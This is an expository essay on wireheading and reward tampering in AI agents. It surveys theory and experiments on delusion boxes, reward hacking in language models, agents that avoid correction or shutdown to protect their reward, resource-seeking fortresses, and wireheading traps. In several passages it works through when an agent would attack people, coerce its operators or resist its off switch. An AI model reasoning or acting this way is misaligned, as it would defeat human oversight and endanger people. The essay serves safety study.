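3. *It has no strong initial bias towards the distal model.* A program that has only ever seen chessboards probably does have such a bias. "I am rewarded for winning" is a far simpler theory than one with a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records who won.
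4. *Testing the two models is cheap.* This fails for an agent that cares only about the next few steps. An agent that has stopped learning can't run the test at all.
5. *If nobody can find a theoretical reason why a feat is impossible, an agent with enough ways to act can probably manage it.* Cohen has proposed sealing an agent and its operator in a room together for the length of each task, so that there might be such a reason.
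6. *A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.* This is close to a definition of "sufficiently advanced", and it leaves open when anyone will build such an agent.

The third assumption matters most to the claim about evidence, because if the agent's observations fit both models equally well, its initial bias determines which one it favours. Cohen doesn't need the agent to favour the proximal model, only not to rule it out before a test becomes worthwhile. He thinks an agent with economically useful work to do will need a detailed model of computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model will require little extra modelling. That is plausible for an agent that plans in the open world, but less so for one that works in a narrow simulation. Designers could also try to bias an agent against the proximal model, since a strong enough bias would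 block the argument even in a very capable agent.

### Agents that would refuse

Ring and Orseau's agents score a history by what they observed in it. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, rejects that premise. His agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has seen and done. It then assigns utility to the states the model describes, weighted by their probabilities. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged them reasonably happy from this mental model of the house, not from anything he could see or hear.

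A robot of this kind could assign 1 to a clean floor and 0 to a dirty one, so its expected utility is the probability that the floor is clean. Suppose that probability is 0.1. One sweep, which works eight times in ten, raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.82. Taping up the photograph leaves it at 0.1, even though the camera now shows a clean floor, because the robot's model includes its own action, which accounts for the picture.

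Hibbard had to assume that designers can describe a clean floor before the agent has learned its model of the world. They might supply text, images or measurements, and the agent would search its model for a match. The agent fails if it finds none. If it matches the wrong thing, such as "the floor as it appears on camera", it is again unclear whether its goal refers to the signal or the world. Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from examples and doesn't prove that a broad class of agents will avoid deluding themselves. In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he adds that the method needs an accurate model, but that an agent without one has simpler problems, just as he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

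Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to spare designers from writing the utility function. Their agent treats reward as evidence about a utility function it doesn't know. This alone doesn't prevent wireheading, because the agent can manufacture evidence. In their example, a chess program assigns a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss as −1 and 1/3 to one that scores a loss as +1. If the program loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1, only the second function fits the evidence. That function scores the loss as +1, so the program prefers this plan to playing for a neutral position, which both functions score as 0.

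Their remedy restricts which actions the agent may consider. An action is allowed only if the agent's probabilities for the rewards it would observe match those implied by its current beliefs about the utility function. Faking the reward fails this test because the program is certain it would observe a 1 but assigns only a 1/3 probability to the utility function that would justify that reward. Under the restriction, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position.

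Everitt and Hutter compared the two kinds of agent in a toy world with 20 states, each combining one of five real situations with one of four sensor settings. The ordinary reward-maximiser always chose the setting that reported the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent took only permitted actions, and in most configurations of the experiment none of these altered the sensor. But each agent made only one choice, and the proof covers only single choices. Everitt and Hutter also point out that some utility functions assign value to the delusion itself. Designers would have to exclude those functions from the set the agent considers, which amounts to giving it the bias that Cohen's third assumption rules out.

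Another defence concerns changes to the rule that computes the reward. A standard agent values a future state by the reward it will receive there, under whatever rule is then in force. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that instead score every plan by their current rule, an idea they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. If a cleaning robot of this kind considers rewriting its rule to always return 1, it judges the result by its current rule. The floor would still be dirty, so the plan scores 0.

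But an agent that values the future by its current rule may not want anyone to correct that rule. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems will try to preserve their utility functions. Everitt and colleagues show when this happens, using a version of their grid of rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds, but the agent's initial rule rewards rocks. A visit to the user corrects the rule, and a pair of switches lets the agent change it.

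A standard agent does best by setting the switches so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, and then collecting both. An agent that uses its current reward rule and foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and the switches, and gathers rocks. An agent that uses its current rule but plans as though its future actions will still follow that rule has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches. In the example, it gets the correction and gathers diamonds.

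The last design does what the designer wants under two conditions, according to Everitt and colleagues. First, the rule must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the rule, for instance, the agent might change it to persuade them that the agent would cooperate. Second, the rule must score states of the world, not the rule in force at the time.

Even then, the design doesn't stop an agent from feeding its rule false inputs. The agent could cover its camera lens with a photograph, and the unchanged rule would give it full reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine the design with Hibbard's idea, so that the rule scores the agent's beliefs about the world rather than its latest observation. That works only if the rule can interpret those beliefs correctly. Cohen objects that, outside a known environment, designers would have to know what every string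 of actions and observations meant about the state of the world. He considers false inputs the real danger. He thinks an agent that plans with a model has no reason to tamper with a reward function it already knows, because it doesn't need to model the function as something it could change.

### Do trained agents want reward?

These proposals all concern how an agent should score its plans. In his post *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner questions the earlier assumption that an agent trained with reward chooses its actions in order to get reward.

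During training, reward strengthens the computations that led a neural network to the rewarded action. Rewarding a robot for clean floors would strengthen its habits of spotting dirt and sweeping it up. If the robot later worked out that a photograph would trigger the same reward, none of those habits would give it a reason to want the reward triggered. Turner doesn't claim that a trained agent could never want reward, only that we shouldn't expect it by default. His argument doesn't challenge Ring and Orseau's result about agents that do maximise reward.

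Cohen's main reply considers an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the early rounds to learn what each game rewards, and then pursue that. Cohen concludes that the agent deliberately optimises reward and would discover that the same strategy works in other settings. One opponent answered that people faced with a new game start with expectations about what counts as success and revise them as they play. Cohen thought this described the same behaviour in different words.

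The example shows that a capable agent must sometimes use reward as information, but not what the agent would do if the score conflicted with the aim of the game. A commenter on Cohen's essay compared the agent to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but refuses them because they would change what he cares about. The monk has formed the hypothesis and understands it, but it doesn't motivate him. Cohen's reply is more persuasive for an agent trained on so many different tasks that they have only the score in common, because "get a high score" is then the simplest aim that fits them all.

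The two sides also disagree about how much human behavior can tell us about artificial agents. Humans learn partly from reward signals in the brain, but most don't devote their lives to stimulating those signals. Cohen thinks this is weak evidence about artificial learners, because people also have drives that no reward taught them, such as sexual attraction that begins before any sexual experience. If evolution gave us many of our goals directly, it isn't surprising that we don't pursue reward at all costs, but an agent whose goals come only from reward might.

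Turner's argument does not rule out wireheading in an agent that stumbles on tampering during training. The resulting reward will reinforce whatever led to it, including the tampering, even if the agent had no prior interest in reward. Whether an agent learns to seize its reward signal therefore depends largely on what it happens to try while its habits are still forming.

### Tampering by language models

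In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early experiment with language models, Denison and colleagues looked for tampering that training hadn't directly rewarded. They trained a model on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards. The early tasks rewarded flattery, and a later one could be passed by altering a checklist. They then gave it a new task with access to the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. A comparison model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials.

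A model that learns to exploit rewards in milder cases can go on to tamper with the reward mechanism itself, though this rarely happened in the experiment. The result fits Cohen's account of an agent that has learned to pursue its score. It also fits Turner's account, since a model that had learned to edit whatever keeps it from passing would behave the same way without any desire for reward. The models are now old, so the 0.14% rate doesn't show how often current models would tamper.

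In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) moved from artificial tasks to coding environments that the AI company Anthropic used in real training. They gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat, and it learned to cheat. It then also misbehaved in ways that the training hadn't rewarded, including attempts to sabotage other work. When the instructions during training presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The exploits mostly concerned the tests that scored the code, so this is evidence about reward hacking in general more than about wireheading. It does support one part of Turner's case, because the same reward for the same cheating left the model with different dispositions depending on how the instructions had described the cheating.

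### A test of judging by current values

The proposal that an agent should judge changes by its current values was largely theoretical until recently. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) implements a version for standard reinforcement learners. The method treats each new experience as a possible change to the agent's values. Before learning from an experience, the agent makes two temporary copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the experience and one without. It then scores both copies' behaviour with its current estimate of return, and keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

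In one test, an agent must move a box upwards. A cell at the bottom of the grid gives a spurious bonus of 5, which the agent can keep collecting by moving the box down. An ordinary learner finds the bonus and abandons the task. An agent with the new method predicts that learning from the bonus would lead it to move the box down, which rates poorly under its current values, so it discards the experience.

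Opryshko and colleagues ran the method on four gridworlds and three simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds for each. Ordinary learners exploited the flawed rewards. Agents trained with the method performed about as well on the intended task as agents trained on the true reward, which the method had no access to. Comparing the agent before and after a single training update didn't work reliably, because by the time one update changed the agent's behaviour, its values had already shifted in favour of the exploit. The comparison had to span more than one update.

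The agent must first learn sound values from early experiences that contain no exploits. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected these experiences in a safe version of each task. For the control tasks, random behaviour was enough because it was unlikely to trigger the exploit. In the box-moving task, an agent without these early experiences used the exploit, as an ordinary learner did. The agent avoided the exploit on some random seeds after 100 steps of preparation and on all of them after 300.

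Clean early data may account for much of the success. Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler version without the check, training the agent on a reward model that they fitted to the early data and then froze. This agent matched the agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The check helped where the frozen model contained errors. In one such task, a forbidden shortcut reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present, and the agent without the check learned to exploit it.

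If the agent's estimate of return is never wrong by more than ε, accepting an experience is also guaranteed not to lower the intended return of the predicted behaviour by more than 2ε compared with rejecting it. But this guarantee applies to one decision at a time, and nothing ensures that ε is small. If the early data already reward the wrong thing, the agent will preserve the mistake. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. An agent that had come to value boosts would accept further experiences that rewarded collecting them.

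The closest test to the delusion box is a gridworld in which the agent waters tomatoes. If it steps into a bucket, every square appears to hold a watered tomato. The method worked here only when Opryshko and colleagues supplied a model of the environment that the bucket couldn't corrupt, so the agent could predict the true state of the tomatoes even when its senses were wrong. With that model, its current values were enough to keep it out of the bucket. Neither this work nor Hibbard's proposal explains how an agent could learn such a model from observations it can falsify.

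## Does an agent that controls its reward become idle?

A cleaning robot that has written a 1 into its own reward memory has no reason to sweep, because its reward can't go higher. One might expect it to sit still from then on, as Eurisko reportedly did overnight. The AI researcher Joscha Bach half-jokingly proposed the "Lebowski theorem", that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward function. If that is right, wireheading might make a dangerous AI harmless.

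The opposite view is that the robot's reward is at its maximum but not exhausted, because its owner could still correct the memory or switch the robot off. The robot's actions therefore still differ in how likely they are to keep the reward at 1.

Both views appear in *AGI and Wireheading*, a discussion on the forum of the AI company Numenta. One participant argued that an AI able to alter its own brain would addict itself to some easy reward and be "no more dangerous than an out-of-control drug addict". Another replied that this depends on whether the AI could still think. An intense high stops people thinking straight, perhaps because the brain's reward system also takes part in ordinary thought. Someone could turn off an AI with the same weakness, but an AI that could still think clearly could take control of its off switch.

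According to a passage quoted under *Reward button alignment*, a LessWrong post, addicts tend to become less capable as their addiction progresses, which limits the harm they can do, but AI has no such limit by default. The passage suggests that designers could add one by giving an AI less computing power as its accumulated reward rises.

### The survival agent

An agent with a delusion box keeps its full intelligence after it takes over its inputs. To make the agent mortal, Ring and Orseau put its code inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it, and an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is there. They compare the reward-maximiser with a *survival agent*, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

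The argument covers a special case in which the environment can change the agent's code only by replacing it with a "simpleton", which takes the same action at every step and sets the delusion box to report a reward of 0. The original agent, if it acts optimally, sets the box to report 1. The reward is therefore 1 whenever the original code is running and 0 whenever it isn't, which is also how the survival agent scores outcomes. Since the original agent and the survival agent look equally far ahead, they make the same choices.

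This result applies to an agent that already knows how its environment works. Ring and Orseau think a learning agent would come to behave the same way, but they don't prove it. The argument also depends on a maximum reward, which the box can supply at every step.

A reward-maximiser protects its reward signal, and it protects its own code only if losing the code would mean losing the signal. If the simpleton that replaced the agent left the box set to 1, the reward would continue, and the original agent would have no reason to avoid being replaced.

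A survival agent can also be idle, because it can do anything or nothing when nothing threatens its code. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, and then restores it. Once the agent thinks it is likely enough to be in this environment, it never takes that action again. It therefore won't find out if the deletions stop, and it keeps to a narrow routine permanently.

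The reward-maximiser can guard its signal because it has to falsify only the reward. A robot that edits its reward memory, for example, can still see its owner coming. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has to blind itself, as a robot would by taping a photograph over its only camera. Ring and Orseau therefore suggest that it might first find a safe place by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. It might also pursue the real goal, unless that was too dangerous.

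But the goal-seeker needs only a short period of safety. If three fake observations satisfy its goal and there is a 1% chance of interruption at each step, the total risk is about 3%. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal, so even a one-step detour to a safe place would be worthwhile only if the total risk were above 50%. The agent that tries to predict its inputs is worse off because it needs the box indefinitely, and any look at the outside world that might help it survive is likely to cause prediction errors.

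### How much protection is worth

Suppose an agent has seized its signal and receives 1 per step, but at each step there is a chance h of losing the signal for good, after which it receives 0. Let γ be its discount factor. The value of its position, V, is the reward it gets now plus the discounted value of still having the signal at the next step:

V = 1 + γ(1 − h)V, so V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

The table gives this value for three discount factors.

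| Chance of loss per step (h) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 1.998 | 91 | 909 |
| 0.0001 | 1.9998 | 99 | 5,000 |
| 0 | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |

With γ = 0.99, removing a 1% risk doubles the value of the agent's position. The agent would go without reward for up to 34 steps to build a perfect defence, even if the risk continued during the work. With γ = 0.5, removing the same risk adds only 0.02 to the value, so the agent wouldn't give up a single step's reward for it. It would still block its owner's hand if it could do so without losing reward, so short-sightedness makes an agent idle only when protecting its position means giving up reward.

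The value of protection also depends on what happens after the loss. If the owner corrects the robot's memory and puts it back to work at 0.9 per step, the robot loses only a tenth of its reward. With γ = 0.99, removing the 1% risk then adds 5 to its expected discounted reward instead of 50. The gain is this small only if the robot believes it will get its old job back, and an owner who discovered the tampering might well scrap it.

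If the owner switches the robot off instead, the range of the rewards matters, because Martin and colleagues' agent values death the same as a reward of 0 forever. For a wireheaded agent with rewards between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome. If the rewards run from −1 to 0, the signal it controls stays at 0, the same value as death. The agent would then be indifferent to being switched off, but it would still resist anyone who tried to restore the accurate signal, because a dirty floor would score −1.

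### Would the agent ever have enough security?

Cohen and Hutter argue in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that such an agent would not become idle. Once the agent that Cohen and colleagues describe has learned that its reward is whatever number its camera records, it will keep trying to raise the probability that the camera will always record a 1. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people could damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to reduce those risks. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. Cohen says in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* that the agent would build "an ever-more-secure fortress" for its sensors, leaving people no energy to grow food.

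The more pessimistic participant in *AGI and Wireheading* compared the agent to a chess player who is already winning but still plays the best move available, even if it raises her chance of winning only from 99.999% to 99.9991%. When nobody is planning to switch the AI off, it can still guard against power cuts, nuclear war or some trick it hasn't thought of yet.

In the table, each tenfold cut in risk is eventually worth about a tenth as much as the one before, but the gain never reaches zero. If the signal is worth 100, the chess player's improvement is worth 0.0001, a ten-thousandth of one step's reward. An agent with another use for its resources might stop there, but Cohen and Hutter's agent has no other use for them.

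Another participant objected that an AI could keep itself safe with less effort than it would take to wipe out humanity. Drug addicts usually hide their addiction from their families rather than imprison them. An AI could kill the first few people who reached for the switch and threaten the rest until they gave up. The reply was that an AI would try to save effort only if its programmers had given it a reason to. The analogy with addicts is also weak because they have other motives, including a strong one not to kill their friends. *Reward button alignment* describes an AI whose designers have deliberately removed such competing motives.

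Using energy may not reduce the agent's reward, but fighting people could make it lose its reward signal. Suppose an attack would remove all risk of losing the signal if it succeeded and lose the signal at once if it failed. With a reward of 1 per step, a discount factor γ of 0.99 and an existing risk of 0.0001 per step, leaving people alone is worth about 99 and a successful attack is worth 100. The agent should attack only if it is at least 99% sure of winning. If people are already threatening it and the risk is 0.01 per step, about an even chance of winning is enough. About an even chance is also enough at the lower risk if γ is 0.9999.

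Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is therefore strongest for an agent that looks far ahead and is almost certain to win. They assume that a sufficiently advanced agent would win. A weaker agent might do better by staying quiet, and would look idle meanwhile.

The agent can't remove the need for precautions by editing its own estimate of the risk. Writing "h = 0" into its memory would make it stop taking them, but it judges the edit in advance by its current estimate, which implies that the danger would remain with nobody guarding against it.

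### Limited ability and larger numbers

An agent may also be idle because it doesn't understand that it could lose its source of reward. The website Reducing Suffering gives the example of a light-seeking robot that presses up against a lightbulb forever. Simple reinforcement learners might wirehead by accident in this way, but they would generally get stuck and achieve little. Even if such a robot were about to lose its lightbulb, it has no model of the world with which to predict the loss.

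A somewhat better agent might estimate the risk only from its own experience. If it starts with no opinion about the risk and has kept its signal for 10,000 steps, it should put the risk at about 0.0001 per step. With γ = 0.99, the most it could then gain from further protection is about 1, so a long quiet period would make it less inclined to act. A more capable agent would be less reassured, because it could work out that an asteroid would destroy its camera even if none had ever hit it.

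If the reward has a ceiling, as it does in Ring and Orseau's model, an agent already receiving the maximum can gain only by protecting it. Without a ceiling, the agent also has a reason to gather resources, because each extra binary digit of memory roughly doubles the largest reward it can store. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of loss per step, doubling the reward raises the agent's expected value from about 50 to 100.5 times the old reward, while perfect security would raise it to 100 times. An extra digit is therefore worth slightly more than perfect security, and the agent can keep adding digits for as long as it can find more memory.

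The height of the cap matters if the agent has other costs. Suppose the electricity for the chess player's improvement costs 0.001. With a cap of 1, the improvement is worth only 0.0001, so the agent doesn't make it. With a cap of 10¹⁶, roughly the number in the AIXIjs demonstration, the same improvement is worth 10¹², so the agent makes it despite the cost of electricity.

An infinite reward would remove the agent's reason to protect the signal. Common formats for storing numbers include a code for infinity. If the agent treated that code as a real reward, receiving it once would make its return infinite whatever happened next. All its later actions would then have equal value, so it would have no reason to be idle either.

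### An agent in a sealed room

Designers could also limit how long the agent has anything to protect. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a response and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. Each episode also has a time limit.

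BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it maximises, so it would gain nothing by building a fortress around the computer. Ignoring rewards from later episodes does more than a low discount factor, which only reduces their weight.

BoMAI may still have an incentive to seek power inside the room. If it found a way to make the operator type a 1 at every step, it would have a reason to keep the door shut until the time ran out. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter claim only that this incentive does not extend outside the room. They acknowledge that BoMAI also has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, which may not be correct.

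Cohen and his coauthors point out a loophole in the argument. BoMAI might suspect that its true reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator types. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that would later alter the stored number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit everything BoMAI has seen, as in Cohen's later example of the magic box.

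Their solution is to bias BoMAI against theories that need a lot of memory during an episode. BoMAI treats each theory of the world as a program and multiplies the program's initial weight by a factor β, which is below 1, for every memory cell the program uses during the episode. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about 1,000. A program that models only the room can wait until the episode ends to simulate the outside world, but one in which outside events affect the reward has to model those events during the episode too, which should take more memory.

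Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter assume that sufficiently accurate programs of the harmful kind always need more memory than the true one. Under this assumption, they prove that the probability that BoMAI ends up relying only on harmless theories approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes but does so less and less often.

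The proof does not show when BoMAI becomes safe, and the algorithm needs far too much computation to run. The evidence for the memory assumption is indirect. Among the better-performing agents on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, memory use increased with environment size. This suggests that larger systems take more memory to model, but the proof requires every accurate harmful program to be larger than the true one. The safety result in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) again depends on a formal assumption, which the paper tests empirically.

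A limited horizon doesn't depend on this algorithm. A commenter on *Reward button alignment* suggests that if developers do train AIs to seek reward, they should try to keep them from caring about anything beyond the current training episode. This could make the AIs less likely to seize control of the reward process. The drawback is that such an agent has no reason of its own to do work that is rewarded only in later episodes.

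### Wireheading as a trap

Some writers have proposed using wireheading to stop an AI that becomes too capable. In *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread*, a contributor suggests a "wireheading trap", a source of enormous reward that is very hard to reach below a chosen level of ability and very easy to reach above it. The AI would do useful work until it passed that level, and then wirehead.

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) describes two versions of a "wireheading bomb". In one, the designers leave the reward function exposed in the AI's source code. An AI that gains access to its code to improve itself will find the reward function, set it to the maximum and stop. In the other, the designers lock the reward function in an encrypted box and hold secret strings of numbers that the box will score as the maximum reward. If the AI escapes, they release a string. Turchin points out that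 the AI wouldn't resist this kind of off switch and would even help people use it.

That is also a weakness, because the AI may try to force people to use it. Stuart Armstrong, whom Turchin quotes, objected that the AI might do "bad enough things" that people would have to open the box. Suppose the AI gets a reward of 0.9 per step from honest work and would get 1 per step from the secret string. If it misbehaves, people will either release the string or shut the AI down, which gives it 0. Misbehaving has the higher expected reward if the AI is more than 90% sure that people will release the string. If honest work gives only 0.5, the AI needs to be more than 50% sure. Turchin worries that an AI could become obsessed with finding the strings.

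Armstrong's other objection is that the AI could create helpers to protect it while it received the reward. The main AI might then be inert, but the helpers would keep working to secure its reward signal. Someone who checked only whether the original program had stopped would miss them.

Another proposal tries to deal with this by taking away the AI's ability to think about the future, so that it would have no later reward to protect. Observers could check that the trap had worked by seeing whether the AI still responded to a sequence of inputs. Removing foresight is equivalent to setting γ to 0 in the formula. The agent's position is then worth 1 whatever the risk, so protecting it adds no value.

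Getting the agent to that point is difficult. An agent with γ = 0.99 judges the change by its current discount factor, so it counts the later rewards that the change would leave undefended. It should refuse the change if it could halve or remove the risk by staying alert. Designers could impose a discount factor of 0 from the start, but the agent would then be useless for any task that takes planning. Present computers also have no sense of time that could collapse as the proposal requires. Stopping the clock would only crash the program, and a program stuck in a loop of high reward could still have a reason to defend that loop. The proposed test is also unreliable because an AI can ignore its inputs while it continues planning.

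These traps work only on an AI that wants reward. Hibbard's robot, which values the clean floor itself, would ignore an easy way to raise its signal, and so would an agent that judges changes by its current reward rule. If Turner is right that training doesn't usually produce a desire for reward, a trap may not catch the systems it is meant for.

Also, if a system stops working whenever it becomes capable enough to hack its reward, its developers will probably make the reward harder to hack and try again. Each repair removes some of the protection that easy wireheading provided, and the systems that eventually work will be the ones that didn't wirehead.

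Turchin presents the bomb as a last resort within a much larger system of safeguards. He calculates that if about 30 measures each had a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all of them would fail would be 4.2%. This assumes the failures are independent, but an AI clever enough to send out helpers before taking the reward would probably get past several of the other measures too.

A safer trap would give the AI a goal that it can reach once and doesn't have to maintain. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes making shutdown the goal. Shutdown is easy to reach, so the AI has no need to pursue dangerous intermediate goals. An AI that has seized its reward signal can still lose it, but one that has shut down can't act to protect its success. It could still set up defenses beforehand if it cared about staying off, so the designers would have to reward it only for reaching shutdown,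 not for staying shut down.

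## Why do some agents settle on silence and others on noise?

The cleaning robot's reward is meant to reflect the state of the floor, but designers can also base an agent's reward on its own predictions. A robot that gets a reward of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its camera's next picture does best in front of a blank wall. If its reward instead increases with its prediction error, it does best in front of a television showing static.

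### Rewarding correct predictions

Ring and Orseau describe a prediction-seeking agent that gets a reward of 1 at each step if it predicted its input correctly and 0 if it didn't. They argue that it will use the delusion box, which lets it rewrite its inputs, to feed itself a predictable sequence. Any predictable sequence earns the same reward, so a robot of this kind could tape any photograph over its lens, even one of a dirty floor.

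They put a limit on how many wrong predictions the agent can make. The agent starts with many hypotheses about its environment, each with a prior probability, and predicts the input they jointly make most likely. If each input is a 0 or a 1, a wrong prediction rules out hypotheses holding at least half of the remaining probability. An agent whose true environment had a prior probability of P therefore makes at most about log₂(1/P) mistakes.

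Suppose the hypotheses that include a delusion box have a combined prior of 1/8, and the agent's exact environment has a prior of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent could make about 1,000 mistakes before it learns to predict that environment, but only about three before it learns that there is a box. It can then use the box to choose inputs it already knows. Ring and Orseau conclude that it will do so as soon as it thinks a box is more likely than not.

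The agent then earns the maximum reward at every step, and further learning only makes it more certain of the sequence it has chosen. It may not even need a box, because an agent that aims to predict all its possible futures could jump into a trap where every action leads to the same observation, as Orseau points out in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

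### The dark room

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think that perception, action and motivation all work by minimising prediction error, the mismatch between the brain's predictions and its sensory input. This view is called predictive processing. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle is a more general version, in which organisms minimise an upper limit on their long-run surprise. Critics raise the *dark-room problem*. A dark, silent room contains almost no surprises, so these theories seem to imply that people should find one and stay there.

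Hunger alone doesn't solve the problem. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020), following the philosopher Colin Klein, explains that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, because it grows steadily until the person dies. The theory has to explain why minimising prediction error would make anyone get up and eat.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, reply that surprise depends on what an organism expects. If an organism has a model m of its world, the surprise of an observation o is −log₂ p(o | m) bits. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 1/1,000 to a day in a dark room without food, and 1/4 to an ordinary day of foraging. The day in the room has a surprise of about 10 bits and the day of foraging only 2. The animal therefore reduces its surprise by leaving the room, even though less happens there. According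 to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, evolution supplies some expectations, such as not being short of water or blood sugar, and experience supplies others.

The reply works only if the expectation survives contrary evidence. If the animal learned from experience alone, a month in the dark would teach it to expect darkness. Sun and Firestone raise a similar difficulty about thirst. Someone who wrongly predicts that they are drinking water can remove the error by drinking or by dropping the prediction. Dropping it may well be easier, so the theory needs a prediction that the person can't revise. But people do go without water during a religious fast, on hunger strike, or when the water is unsafe. If the theory adds an exception for each case, the prediction only describes what people do and no longer explains it.

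Sun and Firestone compare this to an older dispute about behaviourism. The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky answered that if everything people do counts as reinforcing, the word explains nothing. Sun and Firestone think "we dance because we predict that we won't stay still" has the same defect.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, defended the theory by arguing that organisms make optimistic predictions, such as having a full stomach, and act to make them come true. Some of these predictions have a high weight from birth, and people acquire others through habit or from parents and peers. Sun and Firestone replied in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* by adding an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that it would meet every bodily expectation. People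 would probably still leave. Defenders of the theory could answer that people also predict seeing friends or going on hikes, but these predictions are optimistic only because people want those things, so this answer would bring back the desire that prediction was supposed to replace.

Pessimistic predictions are also a problem for the idea that people act to make their predictions come true. Someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight may ask friends to stop them, but according to this idea, the prediction should make them drink more.

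Seth, Millidge and colleagues offered a different defence in *Curious Inferences*, arguing that leaving the room increases prediction error now but can reduce it later, because the organism learns about the world. They think that over long periods organisms minimise a quantity that includes a term rewarding information gain. Sun and Firestone object that this defence doesn't specify how long the period is. They add that people replay favourite songs, which teach them little, and that terminally ill patients take trips they have always wanted to take.

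An agent that just counts its errors benefits from planning further ahead only if the dark room might not last. If it is certain that it can stay in the dark forever, it expects no future errors and can't do better by learning. The information term could still make it leave, but only while there was something left to learn outside. An organism can't stay forever because it would starve, but starvation counts as an error only if the organism keeps expecting to be fed.

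Friston and colleagues' reply therefore explains why an organism with fixed expectations would leave a dark room, but those expectations work much like preferences. Klein adds that a theory of grammar can describe exactly the right sentences and still be wrong about how language works, and he thinks the same is true of theories of the brain. Ring and Orseau's agent has no fixed expectations, since its predictions come only from its prior and its evidence. Designers could make a robot expect a clean floor whatever it observed, but that would in effect give it a utility function.

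### Rewarding surprise

Designers of reinforcement learners have often used the opposite reward, since an agent that acts at random may never reach a distant goal. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for errors in predicting the results of their own actions. One neural network turned each picture into a short list of numbers, called features, and another predicted the next features from the current ones and the agent's action. The reward was the squared difference between the predicted and actual features. This reward falls as a place becomes familiar, so the agent moves on.

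Burda and colleagues ran curious agents in 54 environments, mostly video games, with no reward for playing well. With one choice of features, the agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, a game about knocking out bricks with a ball, losing puts the bricks back in an arrangement the agent has seen many times, so it learned to stay alive. When the agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the game software broke down and began cycling through random background colours.

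The games contained too little randomness to cause trouble, so Burda and colleagues built a test called the *noisy TV*. They used a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the room furthest from the start. Agents that received only this reward never found the goal. With a curiosity reward added, they typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. The television distracted the curious agents and drastically slowed their learning, though in some long runs they eventually reached the goal consistently.

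A coin toss shows why the agent's reward doesn't run out. Suppose the robot can toss a fair coin, predicts the probability of heads, and earns the squared error of its prediction as reward. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 on every toss. If the robot predicts 0.6, the error is 0.16 for heads and 0.36 for tails, or 0.26 on average. The average error can't fall below 0.25, however much the robot practices.

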